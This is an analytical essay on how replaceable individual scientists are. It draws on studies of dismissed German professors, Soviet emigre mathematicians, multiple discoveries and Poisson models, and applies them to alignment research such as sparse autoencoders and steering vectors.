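Students whose departments lost professors suffered badly. Waldinger compared them with students in departments that didn't, using data on all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. The estimates below show how much a student benefited from being in a department that was one standard deviation better. A fall in quality of the same size would do equivalent harm.

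| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their career | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations in their career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are very large compared with the averages. Most of the dismissed professors left Germany soon afterwards, so they could hardly have gone on supervising their students. Simple comparisons between universities are unreliable because good students tend to choose good departments, but these students could not have foreseen which departments the law would damage.

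Colleagues who kept their posts did much better. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department reduced their output, even when those colleagues were outstanding scientists. An earlier working paper of the same title (Waldinger, 2009) found the same when it looked only at colleagues in the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

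In the working paper, losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Many of these coauthors worked at different universities. Only scientists who had published with the dismissed colleague in the previous four years were affected, whereas the American coauthors became less productive whether or not their collaboration was recent. Coauthors therefore mattered in both studies, but the findings differ on how long the benefit of having worked together lasts.

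Departments didn't recover from the dismissals, even though colleagues published as much as before. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the destruction of university buildings by Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. The dismissal of stars did much more damage, because stars had attracted other successful scientists.

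Both results can be true. Suppose one professor in a department of ten writes ten papers a year and the other nine write two each, for a total of 28. If the government dismisses the first professor, the other nine still write 18 papers a year. If the successor also writes two, the total stays at 20. As the others retire, good candidates go to departments with better people, and output may fall below 20 even though no individual has become less productive.

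For the same reason, these figures are limited evidence about mathematics or physics as a whole. Dismissed mathematicians such as Richard Courant, who moved from Göttingen to New York, kept working abroad, and more of them settled in the United States than in any other country. The effect of a dismissal on a university is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the subject, whereas a death ends the person's work everywhere.

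### When talented people arrive

If losing researchers harms a field, gaining them should help it, but this depends on whether there are jobs for them. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30% of them settled in the United States, according to the NBER's summary of Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). The study uses the fact that Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but in statistics the ratio was only 0.06. Americans who worked on integral equations therefore faced a sudden influx of people and ideas after 1992, while American statisticians were barely affected.

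Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive compared with other American mathematicians. They were less likely to write a very highly cited paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. Students of the émigrés did better than other students at the same institutions, but students of American advisers in the same fields did worse, and their losses were larger. In total, the émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote.

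American mathematicians told the *New York Times* in 1990 that they were benefiting immensely from Soviet visitors, and they may well have been right about the ideas. But Borjas and Doran argue that university posts and journal space didn't grow to match, so new arrivals partly took the place of people already there. Comparisons between countries suggest that competition for jobs and for publication both played a part. The result is evidence about how much field capacity matters, and it doesn't show that the émigrés had little to contribute.

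The history in the same paper bears more directly on whether leading researchers can be replaced. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold and other gifted students, and Soviet work in several areas flourished as a result. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed ideas in topology that led to a large body of research. Borjas and Doran say that nobody in the Soviet Union reproduced this research because the country lacked a similar founder. So two large communities with many able mathematicians spent decades on noticeably different questions.

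This history fits the idea that an agenda-setter, someone who opens a line of work that others follow, can have a long counterfactual delay. It is suggestive, not an estimate of that delay, because money and politics also contributed to the difference between the two countries. The Soviet Union had less equipment for computer science, and statisticians there risked trouble over sensitive data.

*Why Stars Matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2014) studied arrivals on a smaller scale, in university departments of evolutionary biology that hired a star. Existing members who worked on related topics became more productive, but those who worked on unrelated topics became less so, and the average didn't rise. The main benefit was that the department recruited better people afterwards, especially at middle-ranking universities. A department may hire a star because it is already improving, so this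 evidence is weaker than evidence from a sudden death or a dismissal. Still, it matches the German evidence that stars do more for a department through recruitment than through their effect on the people already there.

### Why a subject can recover when a department doesn't

These studies appear to conflict mostly because they count the output of different people. A star can give coauthors good ideas while discouraging people with different ideas from entering the field. The star's death then hurts the coauthors and helps the outsiders, so a study of either group alone would give a misleading picture of the field.

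Recovery is also easier for a subject than for a department, because a subject can draw on anyone in the world who becomes interested, while a department has to persuade people to move there just after losing one of the main reasons to go. It may therefore be rational for a university to pay a great deal for a star who would be just as useful to science elsewhere, but a charity that cares only about the subject should pay much less for the same move.

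When a leading researcher leaves, the harm to doctoral students does not look easy to repair in any of the studies. Students can't wait five years for a subject to reorganise, because by then they will have finished or left. Even if someone else soon writes the papers the researcher would have written, the students that researcher would have trained may do worse for the rest of their careers.

### The Ortega hypothesis

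A related dispute is over how much a field depends on its less distinguished scientists. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. On this view, great discoveries depend on many minor contributions, so leading scientists would soon stop making progress without their less distinguished colleagues.

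The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this idea and tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). If Ortega was right, important physics papers should cite many little-known scientists, but the Coles found that they mainly cited a small elite. They suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. Both studies of star deaths cite the Coles to explain their focus on elite scientists.

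Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) tested the Ortega hypothesis on a much wider range of subjects in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They found that highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more than moderately cited papers do. This again counts against the hypothesis, if references are a fair record of what scientists rely on.

Treating citations as a record of influence is a big assumption. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987) objected that reference lists leave out much of the work that influences a paper. A physicist may depend on a routine measurement now listed in a handbook, or on a technician's improvement to an instrument, without citing anyone. And if scientists copy most of their references from other papers, as Simkin estimated, citations will be concentrated on an elite even when influence is spread more widely.

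The Coles' suggestion about cutting the number of scientists also assumes that people can tell in advance which scientists will matter. The newcomers who entered a subfield after its star scientist died had mostly published little or nothing there before, yet many of their papers became highly cited. Anyone judging by the subfield's earlier papers would have thought them dispensable.

The deaths of star scientists don't directly test the Ortega hypothesis. A direct test would need an event that removed many ordinary scientists and left the elite in place, whereas the German dismissals removed mainly productive people. The citation studies make it hard to believe that all contributions matter about equally, but they don't establish that the elite could have managed alone.

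### How far the findings apply to alignment

The life sciences had a huge supply of potential replacements. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, over 300 times McAleese's estimate of 600 people in technical AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently. In alignment, the result probably applies best to topics close to mainstream machine learning, such as interpretability, and less well to a tiny specialism like agent foundations.

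The field's youth also makes it harder to predict the effect of a departure. A star researcher who discourages rivals may harm an established field, but Azoulay and colleagues point out that the same influence could help a new one, where people need shared assumptions and methods to build on each other's work. Several alignment topics are at about that early stage. If a topic's founder leaves during it, outsiders may have no settled question to take over.

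Recovery may also come too late. Newcomers took about five years to fully offset the decline in collaborators' output, which is quick for biology but far too slow for a company that needs a safety method before its next release.

Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds in industrial research, because companies choose their problems partly by what the market rewards. Companies also control who can work on those problems. An outsider in biology who has a laboratory and a grant can usually begin, but one who wants to study the inside of a company's most capable model needs the company's permission. Azoulay and colleagues expect that insiders are more likely to take over where research depends on expensive, specialised equipment. They did find effects of similar size in subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, the closest comparison in their data, but had too few cases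 to be confident.

This is also why Waldinger's comparison between people and buildings doesn't show that alignment can neglect computing power. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, link the quick recovery from bombing to the kind of equipment lost. Ordinary laboratories and basic instruments are easy to replace. So are some of the things alignment researchers use, since anyone with money can rent chips and download an open model. Access to an unreleased model can't be bought in the same way, and a team that loses it may be able to do little useful work.

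The findings about students and recruitment probably apply to alignment more easily. New alignment researchers often learn from a small number of experienced people, whose time limits how fast the field can grow. If one of them leaves research altogether, their papers may be easier to replace than their supervision. A company's safety team may also resemble a German university department more than a biological subfield, because losing its best-known member makes it harder to hire a replacement.

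OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, and within weeks Leike joined Anthropic to continue working on alignment.

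Leike said on leaving OpenAI that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he criticised the priority the company gave to safety. Any later fall in OpenAI's alignment output could reflect those priorities as much as the loss of two people, so the departures were not a natural experiment. The case is also more like the German dismissals than a death, because Leike moved to a rival laboratory. To estimate the effect on the field, a study would have to follow everyone who had been on the team, wherever they went, and compare them with a similar team that kept both its leaders and its computing power.

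## What independent discoveries of the same thing show about replaceability

When two people independently make the same discovery, the time between their discoveries gives some idea of how much later it would have come without the first person. Such cases are therefore more direct evidence of that delay than researchers' deaths or dismissals. But it is hard to decide which discoveries are really the same, and to find out how many had only one discoverer.

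### Lists of multiples

Ogburn and Thomas based their 1922 argument largely on a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently, mostly at about the same time. Merton later studied 264 multiples. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had 1,434 after searching by hand for ten years, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

A longer list of multiple discoveries isn't much stronger evidence of replaceability, because none of these lists comes with a matching count of discoveries made only once. Simonton's cases span 1350 to 1990, and they could be a tenth of the important discoveries of that period or a hundredth. Merton (1963) complained in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that scholars had kept independently noticing multiple discoveries for at least 150 years without taking the idea any further.

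The number of multiples also depends on how strictly the compiler defines "the same". The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that the people credited with simultaneously discovering the conservation of energy had produced separate pieces of the theory, which others then put together. In a mathematical example from Whitty, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow both get credit for a founding theorem of computational complexity, though Levin's result was only roughly equivalent to Cook's. In other cases there is hardly any doubt that the discoveries were the same. Takakazu Seki in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both found the sequence of fractions now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their books were published posthumously in 1712 and 1713.

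The share of discoveries that count as "multiples", meaning that different people made them independently, falls from almost all to almost none as the descriptions get more exact. The useful test for replaceability is whether later scientists could have carried on from either version.

Lists of independent discoveries can also leave people out. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* describes cumulative advantage, in which scientists who are already well known get more of the credit. A little-known co-discoverer may therefore drop out of the record, which would make the better-known discoverer look less replaceable than they were.

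Merton also counted a discovery as a multiple if someone made it again years later without knowing of the first. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and three botanists found them again in 1900. The gap suggests that Mendel was 34 years ahead, even though having several co-discoverers might make him seem replaceable. His case also shows that someone can be far ahead of a field without having much effect on it, because hardly anyone had noticed his paper and biology spent those years much as it would have without him.

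The gap between discoveries can be more than a century. Whitty describes a theorem about symmetry that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott proved independently in 1979, although Camille Jordan had published most of it in 1870. Other mathematicians had overlooked Jordan's result, possibly because it had little use until they had nearly finished classifying the finite simple groups, the basic types of symmetry.

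Some ideas are well within many people's reach but don't spread between fields. In *Re-inventing Willis*, Simkin and Roychowdhury trace the mathematics of cumulative advantage back to a model that Udny Yule proposed in 1922 to explain why a few biological genera contain so many species. Two other groups reinvented an equivalent model in 1992 and 1999, and the later version became famous as "preferential attachment". Yule was clearly not the only person who could have thought of it. But the 70-year gap doesn't show that biologists would have waited 70 years for the model without Yule, because the later groups were working on other problems.

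### How often two groups find the same thing

More recent studies start with a large set of papers or patents and measure what share are duplicates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes one that looked for new technical words in evolutionary biology from 2007 onwards. It found 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks this share is probably too high, since it includes cases where authors used their own new word in two papers.

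Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later scientists regularly cite together because they credit both with the same finding. People who know the subject therefore decide whether two findings are the same, but the method can only identify pairs in which both papers became well known.

A summary quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025) puts the frequency of simultaneous discovery in science at around 2 to 3%. It also gives Clancy's estimate that people reinvent about 8% of inventions per decade, and a study of patent disputes that implies only 0.02% a year, or 0.2% per decade, which is a fortieth of Clancy's figure. Part of the gap must come from the definition, since a patent dispute of this kind requires two inventors to claim the same thing at nearly the same time and then contest it.

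*Scooped!* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies races to work out the structure of proteins. Its data are unusually good because structural biologists deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same protein, even when the slower team never published a paper. The losing teams were 2.5% less likely to publish than the winners and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and they received 20% fewer citations.

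So researchers who lose a race are worse off, but they are far from losing everything. Most of the losers in structural biology stay in the record, which helps anyone counting independent discoveries of the same thing. But we shouldn't expect equally close races in every field. Biologists know which protein structures are worth solving and agree on what a solution looks like. A researcher like Ben, who asks a question nobody else has thought of, has no competitors.

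In other fields, many rivals probably leave no record of their work. Somebody who is six months from finishing when a competitor publishes may move on to another problem. Merton believed that most singletons had such rivals. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence, because people who thought nobody else was close would have little reason to hurry. That is plausible, but the anxiety shows only that scientists expect rivals, some of whom may not exist.

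### What chance alone predicts

Even if every discovery were equally easy for everyone, many would have only one discoverer. Derek de Solla Price compared this to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching up at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. There is one person per apple on average, but only one person reaches for some apples, several reach for others, and no one reaches for the rest.

The numbers follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent random events fall in the same place. With a mean of m discoverers per idea, the chance that an idea has exactly k discoverers is:

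P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

A mean of one gives these figures:

| Discoverers | Ideas out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three | 61 |
| Four or more | 19 |

In a model where no scientist is a genius and every idea is equally open to everyone, scientists miss 37% of 1,000 ideas and find the other 632. Of those 632, 368 (58%) are singletons, meaning that only one scientist discovered them. A singleton on its own therefore doesn't prove that its discoverer was exceptional.

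The same figures count against a strong version of Merton's view. If discoveries were inevitable, scientists would miss very few of them. For scientists to miss only 5%, ideas would need an average of three discoverers each, and about 84% of discoveries would then be multiples. None of the measured rates is close to that.

The Poisson model also fits the real counts badly. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. A mean of about 0.85 gives the right ratio of cases with two discoverers to cases with three, but it predicts only 11 cases with four and two with five or more.

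### Searching for multiples in citation records

Li and colleagues found the same mismatch on a larger scale. To find multiples automatically, they used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references. Nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the references, the paper's disruption index is (80 − 20) / 200, or 0.3. A high score means that later scientists cite the paper instead of the work it built on. About 70% of papers score zero or below.

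A paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40% of all citations to the works on that paper's reference list. Li and colleagues argue that a paper can therefore score highly on disruption only by displacing that one reference. The paper and the reference usually concern the same subject. Highly disruptive papers share a field label with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% for papers picked at random. Li and colleagues reason that two papers that displace the same reference probably serve the same function.

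The team selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. In one example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. The number of papers per group had a long tail, with far more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. Group sizes had the same distribution shape in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in 880 multiples from the Protein Data Bank.

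The long tail seems well established, since it appears in four very different data sets. But it doesn't show that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, as Li and colleagues conclude. We would also expect a long tail if some ideas attract many discoverers and others very few. Suppose half of all ideas have a mean of 1.9 discoverers and half have a mean of 0.1. The overall mean is still one, but scientists now miss 53% of ideas instead of 37%. They miss 90% of the unpopular half, and 95% of the ones they do find in that half are singletons. More ideas therefore depend on one person happening to look when attention is more unequal.

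The grouping can also put papers together that aren't independent, because the author of the second paper to displace a reference may have read the first. Li and colleagues treat the double helix as a multiple, discovered by James Watson and Francis Crick and also by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. Li and colleagues also count only 624 multiple breakthroughs, although they call breakthroughs "multiple, not singular" in their subtitle. Even if each involved four papers, these would make up only a fifth of the 12,564.

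Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a more basic fault, which is that the disruption index can hide the papers Li and colleagues are looking for. If one twin cites the other, every later paper that cites both moves from Nᵢ to Nⱼ, because it now seems to rely on one of the first twin's references. In an extreme case, a single citation changes the index from 1 to −1.

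In 1964, Peter Higgs published a mechanism that gives particles their mass, shortly after François Englert and Robert Brout had published theirs. Higgs cited their paper. His paper's index is −0.27, but it would be 0.28 without that citation. The two teams that announced the discovery of the J/psi particle on the same day in 1974 also cited each other, which lowered the index of one of their papers from 0.80 to −0.64. A cut-off of 0.2 excludes both that paper and Higgs's from the sample. Authors who acknowledge their rivals are the most likely to be excluded, so the method probably misses many of the clearest multiples.

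Kim and colleagues propose using the whole citation network to measure how disruptive a paper was. An algorithm takes random walks from paper to paper along the citations and uses them to learn two positions for each paper in an abstract space. The paper's past position represents the earlier work it drew on, and its future position represents the later work that drew on it. The distance between the two positions measures how disruptive the paper was. Two papers whose future positions are very close have been useful to later scientists in the same way, which makes them candidates for a multiple discovery.

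The team searched 332,518 physics papers for pairs from the same year whose future positions were closest to each other, and found 18,417. They could check only the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 were simultaneous discoveries by the team's definition, but in 30 of the 64 the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The other 34 had independent counterparts, which their authors acknowledged in the text. So the method does find independent discoveries, but fewer than half of the candidates checked were evidence that somebody else could have done the work. Nobody has checked whether the share is similar among less-cited papers.

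### How much longer the wait would be without one person

Taken literally, a multiple rate of 5.6% in a Poisson model means that scientists missed almost 90% of the ideas available to them that year. This could be true, since others can find those ideas later, but it shows that a useful model needs to include time.

Suppose a field finds a certain kind of result at a rate r, so that the average wait is 1/r. If r is 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years. Now suppose one person supplies a share s of that rate. Without them, the rate falls to (1 − s)r and the average wait rises to:

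1 / ((1 − s)r)

Losing a person who supplies 10% of the rate makes the wait 11% longer, and losing one who supplies half of it doubles the wait. The last two rows of the table show what happens if newcomers double the field's total rate while the person's contribution stays the same.

| Field | Person's share | Average wait with them | Average wait without them | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
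| Original | 10% | 24 months | 26.7 months | 2.7 months |
| Original | 50% | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| Doubled | 5% | 12 months | 12.6 months | 0.6 months |
| Doubled | 25% | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |

Doubling the field halves the wait, but it reduces the delay from losing one person by a factor of more than four in the first case and six in the second, because that person's share is smaller and replacements arrive sooner. How hard a researcher is to replace therefore depends partly on the size of the field. The same researcher can be close to irreplaceable in a field of eight and barely noticeable in a field of several hundred.

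The delays in the table are averages over all the results a person might have found, including those that somebody else finds first, where the person's absence causes no delay. When the person is first, everyone else would need on average another 2.2 years in the 10% case, and four years in the 50% case, to find the same result.

The model can also produce multiples. Suppose news of a discovery takes three months to reach rivals and stop them. When the person with a 10% share makes a discovery, there's an 11% chance that someone else makes it within those three months. For the person with a 50% share, the chance is 6%. Both would have records made up almost entirely of singletons, although one supplies a tenth of the field's progress and the other supplies half. A low rate of multiples is therefore compatible with a high degree of replaceability.

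We can't infer from the rate of multiple discoveries how much longer rivals would have needed unless we know how fast news of a discovery travels. A rate of 5% is consistent with another five years if news takes three months to arrive, or another 20 years if it takes a year.

The model ignores the progress that rivals make. It treats a discovery as a random event that is no closer after two years of work than on the first day, but a laboratory that has nearly solved a protein's structure will finish soon, so the true delay is often shorter than the model predicts. The rate of discovery can also change quickly. Edward Lorenz noticed chaotic behaviour in a computer simulation of the weather in 1961, when very few scientists ran such simulations. Many more did ten years later, so the chance that someone else would notice it was rising.

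Independent discoveries of the same result are least common where few people can do the work. Whitty suggests that highly technical methods in mathematics make them rarer, because only a small group can use those methods and its members coordinate. Many people could have posed one conjecture about colouring graphs, and two sources did so independently in the 1970s. Hardly anyone could have settled it, and it stayed open until 1998, when it was settled by a doctoral student whose supervisor was a leading expert in the method.

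Merton thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which he called "still poorly identified". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many people tried and failed. If a funder sees several groups working on a problem and cuts all but one to avoid duplication, the discovery may no longer be inevitable. Suppose each team has an independent 30% chance of success within five years. One team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83%. There is also a 47% chance that two or more of the five succeed, in which case the extra teams will look like a waste of money afterwards.

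According to Merton, duplicate discoveries also help to confirm a result and make it less likely to be overlooked, as Mendel's was during his lifetime. Merton wanted to know how much duplication was best but had no way to calculate it.

### Merton's view of genius

Merton thought genius was real, even though different scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently. In his 1961 paper on singletons and multiples, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called a genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". In his view, others would eventually have made each of the genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all.

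Suppose, in the arrival-rate model, that one person supplies half of a field's rate of discovery and 50 others supply 1% each. Losing any one of the 50 lengthens the average wait for a discovery by 1%, while losing the exceptional person doubles it. Adding another 50 ordinary researchers would make up for losing the exceptional person. In this model, rare ability and field capacity are partly interchangeable, and a funder could in principle compare their prices.

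Merton's main evidence was that great scientists take part in many multiples. He went through about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin acknowledged others had also made, 30 other scientists in all. In one case, according to Today in Science History, Kelvin estimated the size of atoms and later admitted that he had been "quite unaware" of similar work by Josef Loschmidt in Vienna and George Stoney. Similarly, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

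This is good evidence that people other than Kelvin could have made those 32 discoveries. It is weaker evidence about the rest of his work, where nobody recorded a duplicate. As the model shows, he might have made those other discoveries shortly before someone else would have, or years before.

A further problem is that Kelvin's co-discoverers included Hermann von Helmholtz and other outstanding scientists. *Classics in Historiography of Science* argues that individual genius can't explain discovery, because if it did, the same discovery couldn't be made independently several times. But Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, were both geniuses. Their case shows that mathematics didn't depend on Newton alone, not that a large number of ordinary mathematicians would have invented calculus without either of them. A field can depend on a small group of exceptional people even if it doesn't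 depend on any one of them.

Independent discoveries of the same thing can be strong evidence against the claim that one person was irreplaceable, but they leave open whether a field needs rare talent. Researchers would have to study how able the co-discoverers were, as well as count them, to answer that second question.

### The search for singletons

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that scientists who want to make a difference should pay less attention to multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Multiples help explain which parts of history would have happened anyway, but their discoverers may have changed little. Wentworth therefore proposed collecting discoveries that nobody else was close to making and using those as models. His first candidates were Claude Shannon's information theory, Albert Einstein's special relativity,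 penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The nearest work before Shannon's was about 20 years older and had none of the central ideas.

Special relativity is a poor example of a discovery that depended on one person. Einstein himself thought it had been ripe for discovery in 1905, when Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, his theory of gravity, is a stronger candidate. David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations in 1915, but he was building on Einstein's earlier ideas, including the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time. People often misjudge independent discoveries by comparing only when each person finished, and overlooking how much one relied on the other's earlier work.

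Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, had asked a similar question about which advances were most ahead of their time. Scientific progress seemed surprisingly continuous to him, with most breakthroughs drawing on ideas already in circulation. He also suggested adjusting for how fast science was moving at the time, so that speeding up twentieth-century science by 10 years would be about as impressive as speeding up ancient Greek science by 50.

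One objection to both projects is that a late discovery isn't necessarily a difficult one. Frank Morley found an elegant fact about triangles in 1899 that ancient Greek geometers had the tools to prove. Nobody had found it for 2,000 years, and without Morley the wait might have been much longer. Measured by counterfactual delay, his discovery could rank above general relativity. A long delay may mean that a problem was hard, that few people were looking, or that the answer didn't matter much to anyone.

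It is harder to prove that a singleton really was one, because once a discovery becomes public, rivals stop pursuing it and we can't see what they would have done. The most convincing cases are those in which the news did not spread. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek discovered microorganisms in the 1670s but kept his best lens-making methods secret, and other lens-makers took decades to match him. Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his work on algebraic equations was not published until 1846. In those 14 years, nobody else seems to have reached his main ideas. These cases come closest to testing how long others in a field would take to make the same discovery, although secrecy can also slow them down by depriving them of something to build on.

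Several people who replied to Wentworth thought his standard was too strict, because even a short delay can matter a lot. Suppose a field makes one important discovery a year, and each depends on the one before. Someone who makes one of them a year early brings forward every later one as well. In that case, a researcher with a rival only 12 months behind could still have a very large effect. The argument is strongest where the work is serial. If the next researchers were waiting for money, equipment or some other result, the year gained would mostly go unused.

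## Whether alignment's own ideas depended on their authors

Alignment is a good field for checking who was close behind whom. Most of its ideas are less than ten years old, and researchers often post unfinished results online, so the dates show roughly what each group knew when it started. The five ideas below are not a representative sample, because they are all well known and nobody has a full list of alignment ideas to sample from. The delays are guesses based on the dates and on how close other people seem to have been.

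### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The individual units, called neurons, often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of "features", using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing. Training minimises:

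loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations x. The second adds up the strengths of all the active features, c, and α sets how heavily to penalise them.

Two groups published this method about three weeks apart in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), published in September, applied it to two small open models. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a single-layer model and examined 4,096 features in detail.

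The groups were far from independent, although this looks like a textbook multiple. Both started from a 2022 Anthropic paper proposing that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover known features from artificial data. Their report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, thanks Trenton Bricken for comments. According to *Replication*, a post by researchers who repeated the experiment, Bricken had repeated it too. Sharkey also coauthored the Cunningham paper. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

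The field would probably have waited a few weeks longer without Cunningham's team, and might have waited three months to a year longer without Sharkey's group. Other researchers were working on the same problem, but Sharkey's group reported that a couple of them had not thought it obvious that such a simple method would work. Anthropic had run into trouble both with building networks without superposition and with standard dictionary learning, an older family of methods for the same task, so it would probably have reached the autoencoder by elimination. Sharkey's group did little of the follow-up, and wrote in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, from April 2023, that they hadn't had much time for the project.

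The method built on earlier work. *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders for images back to 2011. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun and colleagues broke down a language model's activations into sparse combinations of simpler parts. By 2023, researchers also had a theory of why there should be more features than neurons, and they could use GPT-4 to help label the features. Cunningham's team had GPT-4 describe each feature and tested how well a language model could use the description to predict when the feature would be active. OpenAI had published that technique only a few months earlier.

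By 2026, the method was in use but disputed. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) had found that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained networks and networks with random weights, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network has learned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced one of that team's newer tools, which translates activations directly into text, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of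 LLM Activations* (2026).

Cammarata raised a more basic objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had helped find the example that first introduced superposition, a car feature that seemed to be spread across neurons for dogs. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it, that nobody has published a second example of the right kind, and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. A few weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also reported, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons were useful without a sparse autoencoder, though they may have known of Cammarata's work.

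If Cammarata is right, the near-simultaneous papers of 2023 show that the field was ready for the method, but not that it had diagnosed the problem correctly, because groups that share a premise can make the same mistake. Individual researchers were fairly replaceable in developing the method. They may have been less replaceable in questioning the premise, since that took about six years and came from someone who had helped establish it.

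### Steering a model by adding vectors

Researchers can change how a language model behaves without retraining it. They run it on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set from the other. The result is a steering vector. While the model responds to a new prompt, they add a multiple of the vector to its activations at that layer:

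new activations = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two prompts, and c sets the strength of the effect. Alexander Turner and colleagues posted the method online in May 2023 and described it in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) that August.

Several other groups developed similar methods around the same time. Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022 by a different procedure. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) lists three separate uses from 2023: Turner's group made text more loving, Li's made answers more truthful, and Todd's made a model carry out functions such as naming a country's capital. Zou and colleagues published another version that October. Some of the later groups could have read the earlier work, but Li's paper came out within a month of Turner's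 first post, which left little time for copying.

These groups had different goals, but later researchers could have built on any of their versions. Without Turner's group, the delay would probably have been under three months.

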